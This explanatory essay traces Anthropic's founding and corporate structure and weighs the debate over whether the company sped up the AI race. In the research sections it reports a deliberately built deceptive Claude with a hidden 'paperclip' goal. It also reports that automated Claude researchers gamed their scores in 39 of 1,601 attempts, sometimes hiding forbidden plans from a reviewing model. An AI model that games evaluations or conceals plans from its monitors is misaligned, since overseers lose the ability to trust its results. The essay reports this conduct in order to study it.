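# Anthropic's founding by safety-minded researchers and its effect on the AI race

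## Who left OpenAI and what they founded

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of large language models that people use as a chatbot and businesses build into their own software, and it publishes research on how to make such models safe. Seven people founded it early in 2021, just after leaving OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. They believed that AI could do catastrophic harm and that OpenAI was not careful enough about it. Within a few years, Anthropic was one of the handful of companies at the frontier, a term for both the most capable general AI models at a given time and the companies that build them. In 2023, Vox asked whether an effort like this makes AI safer than it would otherwise be or only brings the danger closer. People have argued about the answer ever since.

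### The people who left

Published counts of the group differ because some include only the co-founders, while others include everyone who moved from OpenAI in the first months. Anthropic names seven co-founders in the prospectus for its 2026 stock market listing: Dario Amodei, his younger sister Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. It leaves out Benjamin Mann, who has worked there since January 2021, but acknowledges that he is "often referred to as a co-founder", according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. At least eleven people had moved from OpenAI by June 2021, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, a profile for *Time*, that Dario Amodei and six senior colleagues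 resigned in late 2020 and seven more followed soon after, for a total of fourteen.

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, had come from Google in 2016. He and his team built GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. In 2020 he also helped formulate the scaling laws, an empirical finding that a model gets better by a predictable amount as its size, training data and computing power increase. The paper that set out the laws lists Kaplan and McCandlish as its first two authors. Kaplan was a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University who consulted for OpenAI but was never a regular employee. Brown was one of OpenAI's first twenty employees, left for a time, and came back in 2018 to lead research engineering, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders*. Olah arrived from Google Brain the same year. His field is interpretability, which tries to work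 out what a neural network is computing from the numbers inside it.

The other two were not researchers. Clark, a former journalist, ran OpenAI's policy work. Daniela Amodei came from the payments company Stripe. At OpenAI she managed engineers and recruiting and led the language-model project with the researcher Alec Radford. Her last role there was vice president of safety and policy.

These were, then, people who knew how to build a frontier model, and that set Anthropic apart from earlier organisations that worried about AI. (Critics add that several of the seven had already sped the field up by building GPT-3 in the first place.)

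### Why they left

The founders have publicly given safety and trust as their reasons for leaving. Dario Amodei told Perrigo that the decision came down to "trust, and having the same values" as the colleagues who went with him. Amodei declined to comment when Perrigo asked whether he had distrusted others at OpenAI. Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that the group thought OpenAI was putting too much weight on commercial products. OpenAI had by then taken $1 billion from Microsoft.

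Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* gives a more complicated account, based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders. To Vima republished it in 2026. Some of the quarrels she describes did concern how to handle a dangerous technology. In 2017, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman raised the idea of selling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, which include Russia and China. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting.

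Other quarrels were about control. In 2018 Dario Amodei agreed to stay on condition that Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would not be in charge. Sam Altman, who was taking over the leadership, promised this. Dario then learned that Altman had also told Brockman and Sutskever that they could fire Altman if he did badly. When Brockman wanted to join the language-model project, Daniela Amodei offered to step down as its head rather than let him join. There were also quarrels about credit. Dario felt that Altman played down his part in the work, and he was angry to discover that Altman and Brockman had not told him they were going to meet Barack Obama. Early in 2020 Altman accused the siblings of plotting against him, and the meeting ended in shouting. At the end of that year Altman went to Dario's house to ask him to stay. Dario said he would have to report directly to the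 board and could not work with Brockman.

Hagey's sources are mostly anonymous, and they worked at rival companies that were both preparing to sell shares, so each side had reasons to slant the story. The central point has some separate support, however, because two years earlier a person who had talked with Amodei in 2020 told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman. Distrust and concern about safety are also compatible explanations, since someone who thinks AI may be catastrophic will care a good deal about whether he can trust the person in charge of it, though the slight over Obama is harder to explain as a safety concern.

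Amodei named terms on which he might have stayed, so the break with OpenAI was not inevitable. The founders' motives matter for that reason, but they do not determine whether founding Anthropic did good or harm. In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei also wrote a memo that contrasted "market" companies, which sell products and expect the benefits to follow, with "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers of AI. He wrote that the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

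### How close the founders stood to the AI risk community

The AI risk community is the fairly small network of researchers, funders and online forums that worked on AI risk before it became a mainstream concern. It overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. People often describe Anthropic as the AI risk community's company, and the description fits some of its founders well.

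The label "safety-minded" fits Dario Amodei and Olah best. In 2016, when both worked at Google, they and four co-authors wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The paper turned a rather philosophical worry into a list of engineering problems, such as how to stop a system from gaming the reward its designers gave it. Another co-author, Paul Christiano, later helped to oversee Anthropic. In 2016 Amodei also shared a house in San Francisco with his sister and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk with close ties to effective altruism. Karnofsky later sat on OpenAI's board.

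Daniela Amodei's link to effective altruism came through her family and later through her job leading safety and policy at OpenAI. An Anthropic spokesperson told Perrigo that neither she nor her brother Dario had ever personally identified as an effective altruist, but that they were "clearly sympathetic to some of the ideas". Anthropic gave this careful answer after a fraud scandal had made it damaging to be associated with the label.

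The remaining four had different backgrounds. Kaplan and McCandlish were theoretical physicists, Clark had been a reporter, and Brown was an engineer who had worked at start-ups and co-founded Grouper, an app for group dates. Nothing in their careers before OpenAI shows that they were members of the community, and their concern about AI risk is evident mainly from what they did from 2020 on. "Safety-minded researchers" therefore fairly describes the group when it left, but it describes the earlier backgrounds of only two of the seven, or three with Daniela Amodei.

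### Early money and corporate form

The first investors had closer ties to the community than the founders did. In 2021, Anthropic announced its Series A, the first large round of investment, which raised $124 million. It was led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has spent much of his fortune on work against existential risk. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who had no ties to the community. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, later held the Series A investors' board seat.

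The second round followed in April 2022 and raised $580 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then the best-known effective altruist in business, led the round. Perrigo puts his investment through FTX at $500 million, about 70% of everything Anthropic raised in its first two rounds. FTX collapsed later in 2022, a court sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud, and the FTX estate sold most of the stake in 2024. For the question of responsibility, Bankman-Fried's ties to effective altruism matter more than his fraud. Ordinary venture capital might eventually have backed such a team, but most of Anthropic's early money came from people who feared the technology it builds.

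Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a stated public purpose. This gives directors some protection if shareholders sue them for passing up profit, but it does not require them to pass up any. Perrigo found it unclear whether members of the public could sue if directors neglected safety. The founders also created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no stake in the company but elect and can remove some of its directors. The first five trustees included Christiano and Zach Robinson, the head of an effective altruist foundation. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Since the listing, the trustees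 choose four of the seven directors. The founders jointly hold a single special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and any four of them can decide how to cast it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reads the prospectus as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

### From fifty people to a stock market listing

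Dario Amodei told Kahn that at the start the founders had no idea how the company would make money. The revenue figures below, from *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), a report on bdnews24, show how much it went on to make. The staff numbers come from Perrigo, Kahn and thezvi.

| Date | Staff | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | about 50 | no figure |
| Late 2023 | under 200 | $41 million in 2023 |
| Mid-2024 | about 500 | $386 million in 2024 |
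| December 2025 | about 2,300 | $4.59 billion in 2025 |
| September 2026 | about 5,300 | $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 |

On 19 November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq at $83 each, valuing the company at around $1.5 trillion. The shares ended the first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Reports of the sum raised range from $81 billion to $107 billion; the higher figure includes private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. By either figure it was the largest listing in history, ahead of SpaceX's in June, which raised $75 billion.

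### What a judgment of the founding requires

Growth on this scale shows that the founding mattered to Anthropic's shareholders, but it does not yet show what difference the founding made to AI. Saying that it made AI safer or more dangerous means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Anyone who judges Anthropic has to say which alternative they have in mind, and many disputes about the company arise because people have not said.

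Whether Anthropic's founding looks good or bad can depend on what it is compared with. If the seven had stayed at OpenAI, Brown, Kaplan and McCandlish would presumably have kept scaling up language models there, so a critic cannot count all of Claude as an addition to the race. Olah would presumably have continued his interpretability research too, which means a defender cannot claim all of his later work as a gain. If the seven had instead founded a research institute that never trained a frontier model, nearly all of Claude would count as extra capability, and a defender would have to show that the safety research needed it. Kaplan thinks it did. He told Vox that the biggest obstacle to safety research is the shortage of chances to experiment on frontier models. If he is right, the institute would have done less good than it seems.

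Judging the founders' decision is also different from judging its results. In December 2020, ChatGPT did not exist and few investors cared about language models. The founders might have chosen sensibly given what they knew then and still made matters worse, or chosen badly and made them better.

Anthropic's direct effects come from its own models, research and tools, while its indirect effects come from how others respond to it. A rival might copy one of its safety practices, or rush out a product for fear of falling behind. Dario Amodei rests much of his case on indirect effects. On the day of the listing, he wrote that if Anthropic can make the right choices on safety and still succeed in business, other companies "will be inspired to do the same", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's 5,300 employees are worth over $50 million each after blockbuster IPO*. He calls this a race to the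 top, and adds that when it works it does not matter which company has the best models. Murgia thinks the indirect effect went the other way. Her *Financial Times* commentary, *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, says the split between OpenAI and Anthropic led to a "race-like dynamic" towards ever more powerful models.

Anthropic's direct effects are easier to establish than its indirect ones because anyone can read its research and test its models, although it is unclear whether someone else would have produced them a little later. Establishing indirect effects requires knowing why people at OpenAI or Google acted as they did. A rival doing something after Anthropic did it is weak evidence of influence, since both may have been responding to the same customers or the same government. Better evidence would be a rival's own documents from the time, or a change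 that followed Anthropic's move too quickly to have another cause. The largest claims on both sides depend on such evidence, which is scarce.

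## The case for founding Anthropic

People who defend the founding of Anthropic mostly agree with its critics that AI could be catastrophic. They think this is a reason for careful people to build it. In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, Anthropic describes itself as a "calculated bet": if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave the frontier to developers who care less. Longer versions of the argument appear in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) and in two essays that Dario Amodei published in 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November. The argument has four premises:

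1. Someone will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. Important safety research needs frontier models, so people who put safety first must be able to train them.
3. A careful company at the frontier can change what its rivals, its customers and governments do.
4. If a critical moment comes, when the decisions of a few companies matter enormously, it is better that one of them is careful.

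Anthropic's account of why it exists has changed in emphasis. In a 2023 document, it gave the need for safety research on frontier systems as a major reason and wrote very little about influencing others. Andy Matuschak's notes on that document, titled *Anthropic*, complained that it did not discuss whether or why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. By November 2026, Amodei was describing influence over the whole industry as the theory that led to the founding. Anthropic may have had both reasons from the start.

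### Why safety research might need a frontier company

In 2023, Anthropic gave several reasons why safety research can't rely on small models alone. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow, since they care about the safety of future models. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models. Anthropic added that renting a model from another company is not enough, because much of this work involves retraining the model or looking inside it.

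Anthropic admitted that safety researchers face a difficult trade-off. Building frontier models may speed up the technology they fear, but if they hold back too far, they will be studying models that no longer matter.

The value of Anthropic's safety research depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, which Anthropic said it did not know. In what it called optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are nearly sufficient, so Anthropic's work matters less. In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible but enough work can prevent it, so the research is most valuable. In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job is to prove this and warn the world. Anthropic also conceded that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, and that it should therefore act as though it may be in a pessimistic scenario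 until it has good evidence otherwise. This is hard to reconcile with training ever stronger models, although Anthropic would answer that it knows no other way to get the evidence.

In 2023, Vox raised the suspicion that Anthropic's theory is self-serving, since it holds that the company needs billions of dollars to do safety research. The theory is self-serving, but it could still be true, and readers can examine the research.

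### What the research produced

Constitutional AI is the technique most closely associated with Anthropic. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. In constitutional AI, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. A model then chooses the better answer from each of many pairs by the same principles, and its choices replace most of the human ratings. Anthropic wanted to turn a small amount of good human supervision into a large amount of AI supervision, because people may be unable to judge the work of systems that know more than they do.

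The technique does depend on scale, since small models are bad at critiquing. But it is also commercially useful, because every company with a chatbot has a reason to want something cheaper than human raters. Anthropic acknowledged that the technique built on existing human feedback training. Another company would probably have developed something similar before long.

Interpretability is more likely to be work that the market would have neglected. A model that behaves well in every test may be safe, or it may behave well only because it is being tested. Anthropic hoped researchers could tell the difference by reading a model's internal computations, much as a programmer reviews code, and called this "a big, risky bet". The successes it could cite in 2023 had not needed a frontier model. Some of its staff had found understandable circuits in image-recognition models before Anthropic existed,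 and the company had since extended the approach to small language models. The argument for doing the next stage at a frontier company is that a safety check is not much use if it works only on small models, and outsiders cannot look inside a closed model.

Anthropic's research on models deliberately built to deceive is also hard to explain by commercial motives. In 2023 Vox sat in on a meeting where Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, described a version of Claude that would openly aim to be helpful while secretly aiming to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to find out whether the deception would survive standard training. Kaplan warned him that training might remove it, because deceiving people is inefficient. Hubinger replied that such a result would be hard to interpret, since the team might just have failed to make a good enough deceiver.

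A company interested only in sales has little reason to pay for research on how its product might lie. It is less clear whether the research needs a frontier model. Anthropic said that it trains dangerous traits into small models and does not plan to do so with models capable of serious harm. That is sensible, but it weakens the claim that the research requires the largest models.

### Claude as a safety researcher

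Claude now does the most ambitious safety research itself. Anthropic explained why it wants this in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026). AI models now help to build their successors, so alignment, the research on making models behave as intended, may fall behind unless models speed it up too.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested the idea in August on ten familiar problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, four AI agents surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained a small model for about half an hour on a single chip, and sent the trained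 model to a separate evaluator. The five could build on one another's results, but they could not use test data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model. Another copy of Claude checked their code for violations.

The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(trained model's score − untrained model's score) ÷ (perfect score − untrained model's score)

Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five tests with a geometric mean. Because this multiplies the scores together, a method got zero overall if any one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

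Anthropic reports that the best methods achieved 26% to 96% of the possible improvement, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also did better than no training on a test that the automated researchers had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Running an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, while the people were paid $150.

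The comparison is biased in favour of the machines. Each human researcher had one attempt and could not revise it, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. On deception, Anthropic highlighted a score of 85% for Claude against 20% for humans, but the human figure is the average of six researchers' proposals, and Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

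Chen and colleagues also caught Claude cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these it resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Its written reasoning usually revealed the cheating, but Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models.

In another experiment, closer to real use, Chen and colleagues gave an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of its alignment training to Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and reached a score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training. However, Sonnet 5 was working to improve its score on the same kind of simulated conversations that the researchers used for this comparison. The result also covers only ten problems that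 people already know how to measure.

Only this last experiment needed access to a frontier company's unreleased model. The main study trained small models that Google, Meta and others had made freely available, and Anthropic has published the code. A university could have run that study as a paying customer, though some company, not necessarily Anthropic, first had to build a model as capable as Opus 4.8.

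Methods like these also have a limit that more work of the same kind may not remove. They need a test that can be scored quickly, but some of the most worrying failures may appear only after days of independent work, or have no test at all. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

The research supports the claim that some safety researchers need deep access to frontier models. It gives less support to the claim that they needed a new company, since they could have had that access at OpenAI or Google. Defenders reply that access is not much use if the people in charge have other priorities, and that the founders had already tried working at OpenAI.

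### How the race to the top is supposed to work

If much of the research could have happened elsewhere, the case depends more on Anthropic's influence. Amodei thinks a careful and successful company sets an example, and that rivals can use the technical safety methods Anthropic publishes. He also thinks its public reports on risk help society oversee the industry, including companies that would not change voluntarily.

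Recruitment puts more direct pressure on rivals. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, which he calls X. When they accept, he tells them, "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. Amodei compares this pressure to Adam Smith's invisible hand, and thinks people underestimate it because nobody coordinates it.

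The story is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But it is Amodei's account of what happened inside other companies. He does not say what X was, and a company can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise X whether or not it mattered to them. Rivals may then get a false impression of what recruits want. There is at least one case where a rival responded quickly and in public. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same, as Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, reports. (Mowshowitz says that the companies have since given evaluators less than they promised.)

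Mowshowitz's main objection is to the strategy as a whole. Amodei admits that the race to the top works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into two races at once, because they copy some of its safety practices but also hurry to match its models. This is worthwhile only if the extra safety is enough to deal with the extra capability, and he thinks even Anthropic's own standard of safety is "woefully inadequate". The pressure to match its models is probably also stronger, since a company losing customers to a better model has to respond, while one losing a few recruits over a safety practice can accept the loss.

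He adds that a company can race to the top from second place. Amodei agrees in a footnote, though he says the effect is weaker. So a careful company's influence does not by itself justify leading. Leading would be justified if the additional influence that comes from being first outweighed the additional acceleration, but Amodei does not estimate either.

A defender can reply that talented people and large customers want the best models, so a company that falls too far behind will be ignored. Amodei also believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though Mowshowitz thinks he asserts this without arguing for it. Much of their disagreement is about how hard alignment is. If careful work steadily reduces the danger, every good practice that a rival copies is a real gain. But if controlling very powerful AI requires a scientific advance that nobody has made, good practices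 will not be enough. The world would then mainly need more time, and the race reduces the time available.

### A careful company at the critical moment

The fourth premise is about what frontier companies could do in a future emergency. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked on catastrophic risk from AI during his almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, explained his move to Anthropic in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thinks frontier companies are unusually well placed to study frightening behaviour in their own models and show it to the public, to switch a large part of their effort to automated safety research at the right time, and to call for regulation or a pause. A warning from an industry leader is also more credible than the same warning from an outsider.

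But a company in this position has a great deal to lose by acting. Matuschak observed that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that if they claim they will resist, they need to explain how. Carlsmith is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business, and he wishes he were more confident that it would drop out of the race if it should. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has not explained why he expects to find this out in time, or why he would then stop.

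Defenders point to the company's legal form. Daniela Amodei told Vox in 2023 that investors who care only about returns might want to put their money elsewhere. That is less reassuring now that the company is listed on the stock market. The founders' special share still lets them outvote other shareholders on general matters, but it does not stop their own wealth from tempting them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that people should take Dario Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power, rather than look for a more trustworthy company.

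### Whether someone else would build it anyway

The case for founding Anthropic depends most on the premise that someone else would build powerful AI if Anthropic did not. Carlsmith is unusually blunt about this for someone who was about to join the company. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's entire future at 10% or more, and he does not think better medicine or faster economic growth can justify that risk. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. Without that premise, Anthropic would be helping to create a danger without sufficient reason, and its research and good example would only partly remedy it.

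Amodei relies less on the premise, since he thinks the benefits are very large and AI can be built safely. This is why Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every country and company took part. Someone whose only reason for building AI is that others will should say yes.

There are good reasons to think that others would have built advanced AI if safety-minded researchers had not. Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the AI risk community, points out that computing would have kept getting cheaper even if nobody who cared about alignment had founded an AI company. Training a model equivalent to GPT-2 now costs about $20. He argues that somebody would have done it eventually, and that the leaders might then have been companies such as Google and Meta. Carlsmith considers the objection that Anthropic should stop because it would want everyone to stop.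 He answers that some competitors appear ready to continue whatever anyone else does, so they would ignore Anthropic's example.

Karpf rejects the idea that any AI future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable and therefore what companies build. Amodei now partly agrees, since his call for governments and companies to slow down together makes sense only if people can choose the pace. He says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, and he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That is a reasonable point about research, but he also says that a slowdown now would give society time to deliberate, and extra time in 2023 would have helped with that too.

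The premise is also ambiguous about timing. Alexander's argument shows that someone would have built powerful AI eventually, but a few years' delay could matter a great deal if people used the time well. To clear Anthropic of responsibility for the acceleration, a defender would have to show that the company made little difference to when powerful AI arrives. That claim is much harder to believe, and Amodei's admission that being ahead accelerates the field counts against it.

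A defender therefore has to weigh the good Anthropic does against the speed it adds to the AI race. Carlsmith does this and concludes that the company is probably good for the world, though he is less sure than he would like to be. The present situation seems worse to him when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he warns that this comparison can mislead unless it includes what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

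## The case that Anthropic sped up the race

Other people who share Carlsmith's fears have decided that Anthropic does more to speed up AI development than to make it safer, and two of them used to work there. Jacob Coxon, a researcher in pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building a language model, resigned on 8 September 2026. He left before his stock options vested, as Kim notes in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Shaya Zarkesh, who had led an internal research infrastructure team, quit at around the same time. In November, he explained in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that he was no longer confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed.

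The longest criticism came from outside the company, in an essay that circulated in the AI risk community in September 2025. The essayist accused Anthropic's leading researchers of acting as moderate accelerationists, people who speed AI up while giving safety as their reason. According to the essayist, the researchers scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, founded a company and competed on capabilities, lobbied for policies that left Anthropic with little accountability, and built ties with military contractors and the US armed forces. The essayist also said they campaigned about speculative risks that are cheap to address while playing down existing harms that would be expensive to fix.

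The essayist says openly that this case is one-sided. The last three items are more about whether Anthropic behaves responsibly than whether it sped anything up. The essayist bases the verdict on the first two, though the first happened before Anthropic existed. In the essayist's view, each brought advanced AI so much closer that nothing the group did later could make up for it.

### What the founders had already done at OpenAI

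Dario Amodei's route to GPT-3 began with safety research. In 2017 he, Brown and Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback on toy problems, such as teaching a simulated figure to do backflips. Amodei then wanted a language model good enough that people could discuss human values with it, so he worked with Radford to build bigger ones. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training.

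Amodei wanted GPT-2's successor to be far larger. According to the journalist Karen Hao, Microsoft was about to supply OpenAI with a supercomputer containing ten thousand of Nvidia's best chips, at a time when researchers thought a few dozen chips was a lot. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once on one model. He thought OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but hold the model back at first, so that careful people would have time to make it safe before anyone else caught up. Some colleagues doubted this would work, and others argued for growing more gradually. The resulting model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters.

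The plan failed at the second step. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, and Amodei apparently felt that Altman had misled him. Researchers at Google and Meta began asking their bosses for the resources to build something similar, and DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, put more effort into language models. By then the founders had also published much of the method in the scaling laws paper and the GPT-3 paper. The essayist guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle removed most of the obstacles.

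Defenders say someone else would soon have done the same. Hao's reporting counts against them, since she found that neither Google nor the Chinese companies put very large sums into scaling until ChatGPT had shown there was a market. But her reporting also weakens the critics' case, because if the executives at Google and Meta could ignore GPT-3 for two years, it did not start the race by itself. Amodei was not the only person at OpenAI who wanted it either, since Sutskever, Brockman and Altman all backed the plan for their own reasons.

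A subtler defence concerns the "hardware overhang". Chips keep getting cheaper and more plentiful whether or not anyone trains large models on them. If every company holds back, the first to stop can scale up very suddenly, leaving society little time to adjust. Christiano has written that this effect was real, and guessed that it mattered more than all the extra work safety researchers would have done if progress had been slower. The essayist replies that demand for large models led Microsoft to build more data centres and Nvidia to make more chips, so scaling helped rebuild the overhang it was supposed to reduce.

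Who is right about the overhang depends partly on how people will learn to control AI. If they learn by working with early, imperfect systems, it may be worth losing a few years to get those systems sooner and have them improve more slowly. If they need a theory first, losing those years is a serious setback with little benefit.

The scaling laws and GPT-3 were not effects of founding Anthropic. GPT-3 was already on sale when the founders resigned, and it would have stayed on sale if all seven had retired. Complaints about that work therefore count against the founders, and against the idea that they were habitually cautious, but they are irrelevant to comparing a world with Anthropic to one without it. The founders' reasoning is still relevant, because they again proposed to reach the frontier first and be careful once there. That plan had failed at OpenAI because somebody else controlled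 the release. The founders could reasonably infer that they needed their own company, though the essayist thinks they needed a different plan.

### How a safety company could speed up the field

Critics describe several ways that founding Anthropic could have sped up AI development, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The simplest argument is that another strong competitor shortens everyone's lead. A company can spend part of a two-year lead on testing, but may feel that it can't if its lead is only three months. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI and Google to focus single-mindedly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. He says he had hundreds of conversations after he left, including with employees of other AI companies, but he does not report what any of them told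 him about this.

A defender of Anthropic can answer that a lead helps only if the leader would use it to improve safety, and the founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would. OpenAI was also already competing with Google. These points weaken the charge for 2021, when Anthropic was one small company among several, but they are less convincing for 2026, when it is one of the leading competitors.

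Anthropic's models may also push the frontier forward directly, by showing rivals what is possible and what customers will pay for. The essayist gives three examples. In 2023, a version of Claude could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times as many as ChatGPT could. In 2024, Anthropic had a model that programmers preferred for large projects. October 2024 brought the first release of an agent that could operate a computer's browser for its user. (Zarkesh joined that month and started out on research of this kind.) The essayist concedes that none of these went far beyond the state of the art but objects to their direction, since a safety researcher ten years earlier would probably have put "connect it to the internet and let it act by itself" on a list of things not to rush.

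Zarkesh makes a broader claim about the frontier and adds that Anthropic has accelerated China through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. If he is right, every improvement to Claude also partly improves its Chinese competitors, including those Anthropic least wants to help. In its defence, Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up the field. That policy closes off one way for ideas to spread but does not prevent distillation, which needs only access to the finished model.

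Anthropic's spending is also part of the case. In an investor pitch that leaked in April 2023, it proposed to spend a billion dollars over eighteen months on a model ten times more capable than the strongest at the time. Sums like this pay for engineers and chips, and orders for chips encourage Nvidia to make more.

One participant in a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum of the AI risk community, replied that Anthropic is only a middleman. Investors want to pay for AI research and researchers want to be paid, the participant argued, so without Anthropic the same money would have passed through OpenAI, Google or Meta. The participant also made a rough calculation. If the world spends $200 billion on making AI more capable and $0.1 billion on making it safe, adding $10 billion to capability spending increases it by 5%, while raising safety spending to $1 billion multiplies it by ten.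 A company that adds to both could therefore do much more for safety than for capability, even if it spends most of its budget on capability.

The arithmetic works only if more money speeds up safety research, which another participant in the discussion doubted, arguing that capabilities research has produced a recognised breakthrough every few years, each building on the last, while alignment research has produced nothing comparable in two decades. If each insight depends on an earlier one, ten times the money will not bring the last one ten times sooner, and researchers need time more than money. On that view, a company that gives up time to gain money for safety research makes a bad trade, even if it gains a lot of money for little time.

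In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a running series of posts on the same forum, Samin rejects the middleman's premise. When told that artificial general intelligence is coming whether he likes it or not, he answers "Nope." He is more hopeful about telling the public what LessWrong's readers already know.

He also argues that Anthropic's reputation lets it recruit people no other company could. Dozens of its staff, he says, work on making models more capable because they think it is good for the world to have Anthropic at the frontier, though they would refuse the same job at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If so, the usual excuse that somebody else would have taken the job is weaker, because these people are talented and, by their own account, would otherwise have stayed out of capabilities work.

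The essayist thinks a reputation for safety misleads outsiders too. When researchers who are scaling up models also promote interpretability as a way to understand them, they imply that safety work will catch up with the danger they are creating, and people who might have opposed the scaling become less worried. The essayist suggests that the AI risk community would have seen the danger more clearly if Meta's engineers had done the same scaling without talking about safety.

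A good reply to the point about recruitment is that people who would not work elsewhere can also embarrass the company that hires them. Coxon's resignation supplied some of the evidence for this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Few large companies have senior staff who would say this about their own product and expect to keep their jobs. A defender can add that any one recruit has a tiny effect on the date of advanced AI, while a worried person in the right job might matter a good deal at a critical moment.

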